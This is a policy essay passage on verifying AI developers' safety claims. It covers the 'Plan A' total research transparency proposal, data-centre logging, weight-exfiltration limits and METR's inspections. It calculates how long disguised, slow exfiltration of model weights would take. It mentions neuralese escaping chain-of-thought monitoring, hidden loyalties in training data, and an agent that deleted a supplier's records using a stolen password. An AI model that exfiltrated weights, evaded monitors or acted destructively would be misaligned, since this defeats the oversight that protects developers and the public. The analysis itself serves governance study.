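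No arms treaty has used any such method to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Treaties have mostly relied on counting missiles and launchers, and inspectors have sometimes used radiation detectors to check that an object is *not* nuclear. Governments that badly wanted to verify each other's promises still settled for these cruder checks, partly because each new device was one more thing both sides could distrust.

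AI developers could start using cryptographic commitments now, at almost no cost. Sealed chips are good enough for some tests if somebody guards the machines, and zero-knowledge proofs are practical for small calculations, such as adding up training operations. Evaluators can already read sensitive documents at a developer's offices, as METR does at Anthropic. None of these methods lets the public check whether METR's redacted evidence supports its conclusion. A second inspector with a legal right to the full report could check this. A published fingerprint would let her confirm that her copy of the hundred-page report matched the original.

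## The proposal to publish almost all frontier AI research

If the evidence in METR's full report had been public from the start, nobody would need a legal right to the report. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, proposed something close to this, called total research transparency. AI developers would publish nearly all their frontier research, including code, experiments and training methods, while keeping model weights secure. In 2024 Kokotajlo and Ball had asked for much less and would have let a company announce a new capability without explaining how it was achieved.

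The proposal is part of AI 2040: Plan A, a long scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, and it depends on a treaty that doesn't exist.

### A deal between rivals

In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. Neither trusts the other, so each has to see what the other does with its AI chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, so the two governments can control the new supply. They can find most existing chips by checking sales records and looking for very large data centres. The team expects them to account for 98.5% of the chips. These chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can watch the other's companies.

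The companies then keep training better models, up to a limit that both governments raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040 instead of 2030.

Many people reject the proposal's premise. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a round-up by thezvi, quotes Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. A reader who agrees with him can still ask whether developers should publish their research, but the proposal's safeguards depend on the treaty because the two countries' auditors guard the weights and check the logs.

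### Two kinds of data centre and three databases

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. In the plan, inference data centres run only approved models. Anyone can send them a request, but only verified model outputs can leave.

Training and experiments take place in research data centres. Technology companies still own these centres, which sit side by side on shared campuses. American and Chinese monitors make sure that every company records what it does, and the records go into three databases.

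| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, the model's internal activity, most training data and some training settings | No human, including the company's own staff |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, such as code, prompts and chains of thought | People on the site; outsiders can request items |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the research data centre | Everyone, free |

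The site limits how much data can leave, so outsiders bid in a continuous auction for what they want from the transparent internal database. Whatever they buy also goes into the public database, where everyone else can get it free. Outsiders can also rent computing power on the site and experiment on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's researchers, or have an AI read the internal records and write them a report.

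If the agent that deleted the supplier's records had run in a research data centre, its login to the supplier's system would appear in the public log. The supplier could search the log for its own address and identify the developer that afternoon, but anyone else could find the stolen password there too. An agent doing ordinary office work would run in an inference data centre, which has no public log, so the plan would reveal much more about how companies build AI than about how they use it.

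### Copying out a model at one megabyte a second

The limit on outgoing data is about 1 megabyte, or a million bytes, per second. It is meant to stop anyone from copying the weights. A model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A thief who could use the whole connection could therefore steal the model in less than two weeks. Alexander writes that it would take decades, which is true only if the thief can use just a small part of the connection or the model is much larger. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that Anthropic's Fable has about six trillion parameters, though this is an outsider's guess.

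| Size of model | Using the whole limit | Using 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion bytes | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 6 trillion bytes | 69 days | 19 years |

The public log makes the second column more realistic than the first. A thief who bought all the outgoing capacity for 11 days would attract attention, and everything she took would be on the internet for others to examine. So she would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data and send them slowly. The log gives people a decent chance of noticing a theft before it finishes, though it can't block one.

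The limit has a large gap because it doesn't cover the fast connection needed to move finished weights from the research data centres to the inference data centres. The auditors would have to guard that connection by other means.

It also does not protect ideas. A 20-page description of a new training method is roughly 50,000 bytes and could be sent out in a twentieth of a second. The team intends this because it wants the methods to be public.

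Developers can limit outgoing data without a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, notes in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested such limits in 2024 to protect model weights, and that Anthropic's security measures already include them.

### Three ways to publish less

The team also describes three alternatives. In *filtered transparency*, researchers and computers are inside a guarded boundary, along with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors write reports, and the public may get redacted versions. Researchers can go home, and they take what they remember with them.

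*Algorithmic security* would close that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication with the outside. This might protect the methods, but everyone else would have to trust auditors they couldn't contact.

The last alternative is to ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts large training runs and dangerous research but lets people keep using today's safe applications. Inspectors would need to find and visit the chips, but no company would have new methods to reveal. The AI Futures Project team takes the idea seriously but objects, in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, that a complete pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that a longer pause gives covert projects more time.

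| Option | What the public sees | New training runs? | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | About 14% |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | No new research to see | No | Not applicable |

The leak figures depend on what algorithmic progress consists of. A better network design is easy to write down and pass on, but a huge training dataset is not easy to share and would mostly stay in the opaque database, so even total transparency wouldn't give everything away. The team calls the figures very rough best guesses and admits it has no security expertise. It would like specialists to make their own forecasts, including of how quickly the leaks would happen.

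Security specialists have concentrated on protecting weights. The think tank RAND finds that it is highly challenging to avoid significant gaps in weight security, although developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. Its report is of limited help here because algorithms are harder to contain than weights.

Even if the percentages are right, they don't show how much the leaks would help a covert project, because improvements multiply. Suppose researchers find ten improvements, each of which doubles what a chip can do. A covert project that gets 47% of this progress can do about 26 times as much with its chips (2 to the power of 4.7), and one that gets 67% can do about 104 times as much. If researchers find only two improvements, the figures are 1.9 and 2.5. Openness therefore gives a covert project little extra help if regulators succeed in slowing algorithmic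 research, but a lot if they fail. The team's main protection against leaks is to have regulators hold back new algorithms and let most progress come from extra computing power.

### Bad regulation or covert projects

The team prefers openness because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Under its treaty, officials would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous and whether a new training method is acceptable. If research stayed secret, officials would have to rely on the companies' own experts.

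Officials could show the evidence to rival companies, which would readily point out a competitor's recklessness. But those companies would all dislike rules that applied to the whole industry. If the evidence were public, anyone could write an analysis or correct someone else's. Far more people could also do safety research on the latest models.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Companies and non-profits around the world notice at once. The method could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety cases that rely on testing a model before release, because the model would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but the Americans want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping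 agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

The essay welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute, even though each country would be able to destroy the other's AI computers if talks failed. The team replied that it would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that well-informed bargaining would still improve on the present. That is probably true, but a large part of accountability is still missing, because nobody has agreed who would judge the evidence that everyone can see.

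Regulators might also ignore what they see. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in the disasters the team itself imagines, the monitoring works but people fail to act on what it finds, for instance because regulators defer too much to the companies.

Openness could even make the evidence worse by encouraging what the team calls "safety theater". Suppose an engineer wants to test whether a new agent will use passwords it comes across. If the result will be public within the hour, her manager may prefer a test that the agent is sure to pass. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and a few others would see an embarrassing result, so the company would have less reason to avoid looking for one. The plan offers a partial remedy, since an outsider could rent computing power and run the test herself. But she would have to think of the test first, and the people who use a model every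 day are more likely to notice odd behavior.

### Taking away the reward for racing

The team argues that AI companies race to find better algorithms because those algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. If everyone can see a discovery immediately, it is worth much less to the company that paid for it.

The team gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model thinks in strings of numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers want to keep chains of thought readable so that people can monitor them. But each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival develops it first. Under total transparency, a company would know if a rival was trying it, and would gain little by being first to develop it. Under filtered transparency, the temptation would remain, and a company that had invested in neuralese might try to persuade the government that it was safe.

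Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that forced publication would weaken property rights and discourage innovation. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that discouraging new algorithms is the purpose, because nobody can erase an algorithm once it has been discovered. Both sides agree that forced publication would discourage innovation, but they disagree about whether that is bad. Krier's objection is convincing if AI is an ordinary technology that society should want more of, but much less so if faster progress is itself the danger.

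But the team probably exaggerates how much publication would slow the race. A company that made a discovery could still use it first, while its rivals were retraining their models. Companies could also shift their effort to whatever stays hidden, especially training data, and would have good reason to argue that more of their work belonged in the opaque database. Krier cites research by Epoch AI suggesting that algorithms have become less important relative to computing power. If so, publishing them would remove a smaller part of the leading companies' advantage. Even a slightly narrower lead could make the race more dangerous, as it does in the race models, unless an agreement restrained everyone.

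### Help for whoever is hiding

Publishing the logs would make it harder to cheat inside the licensed data centres. A company planning an illegal training run might outwit a few overworked auditors, but it couldn't predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders would try.

A covert project outside those data centres would leave nothing in the logs, and its staff could read everyone else's research. If the two governments found 98.5% of the chips, the remaining 1.5% could still be in one country's secret programme. Alexander reports that the team calculated such a programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The calculation relies on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much computing power a covert project would need. The sympathetic review *Plan A by AI 2040* calls transparency a great goal "provided that covert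 projects can be suppressed", but its writer has become more nervous about whether they can be.

One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants nearly the opposite policy. He fears that researchers will discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centres useless. He would allow only people with security clearance to learn about advanced methods, as governments have done with nuclear weapons and some radar technology. The main benefit, in his view, would be slower research.

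One objection in the same discussion is that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly use it and neither could be sure that the other hadn't. Secrecy would keep the method from small groups, but it wouldn't make the treaty more stable. Kokotajlo's team also worries that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

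A government that starts with filtered transparency can publish more later, but it can't withdraw an algorithm once it is published. This is a good argument for opening up gradually, particularly while nobody knows how many chips are missing.

### Watching companies and governments

Total transparency would also help the public check for secret loyalties, since a company would have to record every step of training. The team first argued that outsiders could audit training code and data more easily than weights. In the comments on its reply to Krier, a team member later conceded that most of the data would be in the opaque database, where only an AI could audit it. A secret loyalty could well be in that data. Outsiders could still experiment on the model inside the data centre, which would give them a much better chance of finding a hidden goal than they have today. However, they would have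 to trust the AI that searched the data for them.

The team thinks openness would also restrain governments. At present, an official can call a model dangerous without showing why. If the research were public, courts and citizens could look at the same evidence as the regulator and judge whether a company's punishment was fair.

Krier thinks the plan would give governments too much power, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that monitoring equipment in the inference data centres would let them read what people ask their AI systems. The plan allows some private use that leaves no record, but according to the essay only about one chip in a million would be available for it. The team replied that surveillance would be even worse under most of the alternatives, and that its plan would still work with a much larger private share. That concession is important because publishing research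 doesn't require governments to read anyone's conversations. Citizens could know exactly how a company trained its model and still be unable to stop an official from reading their medical questions.

The plan would face fierce opposition. The team expects the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike it, since companies would lose their secrets and the country would lose part of its lead over China. The American government might also have to pay for existing methods, because the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property. Some people in the industry are more sympathetic. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, doesn't agree with the whole plan but loves its push for transparency and wider access. The team says Plan A could work with less than total transparency.

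### What Ajeya Cotra learned by asking

In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra explains why total transparency sounded so good to her after she worked on METR's study of rogue deployments at four AI companies.

METR had to show in advance that each fact it hoped to publish was closely connected to the risk that AI systems would act against their makers' intentions. It therefore had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence, and then write questions to fit. It asked whether a model used neuralese, for example, and all four companies said no. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have revealed a problem that METR hadn't thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

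Cotra's contacts at the companies passed the answers to lawyers and communications staff, who produced an official response. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information. Once the companies had finished their redactions, Cotra could talk to more people, who raised many points that her group had missed. In another exercise, one METR employee had to hide his findings from his manager for three weeks.

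This is good evidence that confidentiality makes inspections worse as well as harder for the public to check. It comes from one organisation, but few others have tried such inspections. It also supports a less drastic remedy than total transparency, since many of Cotra's difficulties would shrink if inspectors could ask open questions and consult more experts in confidence.

Cotra doesn't expect total transparency, which would require forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and persuading the United States to surrender much of its lead. She thinks a more limited system of outside auditing is likely, and is especially hopeful about placing evaluators inside the companies. A few months later, METR staff got desks at Anthropic, where they could see things for themselves instead of relying on a questionnaire, though Anthropic can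 still redact what they publish.
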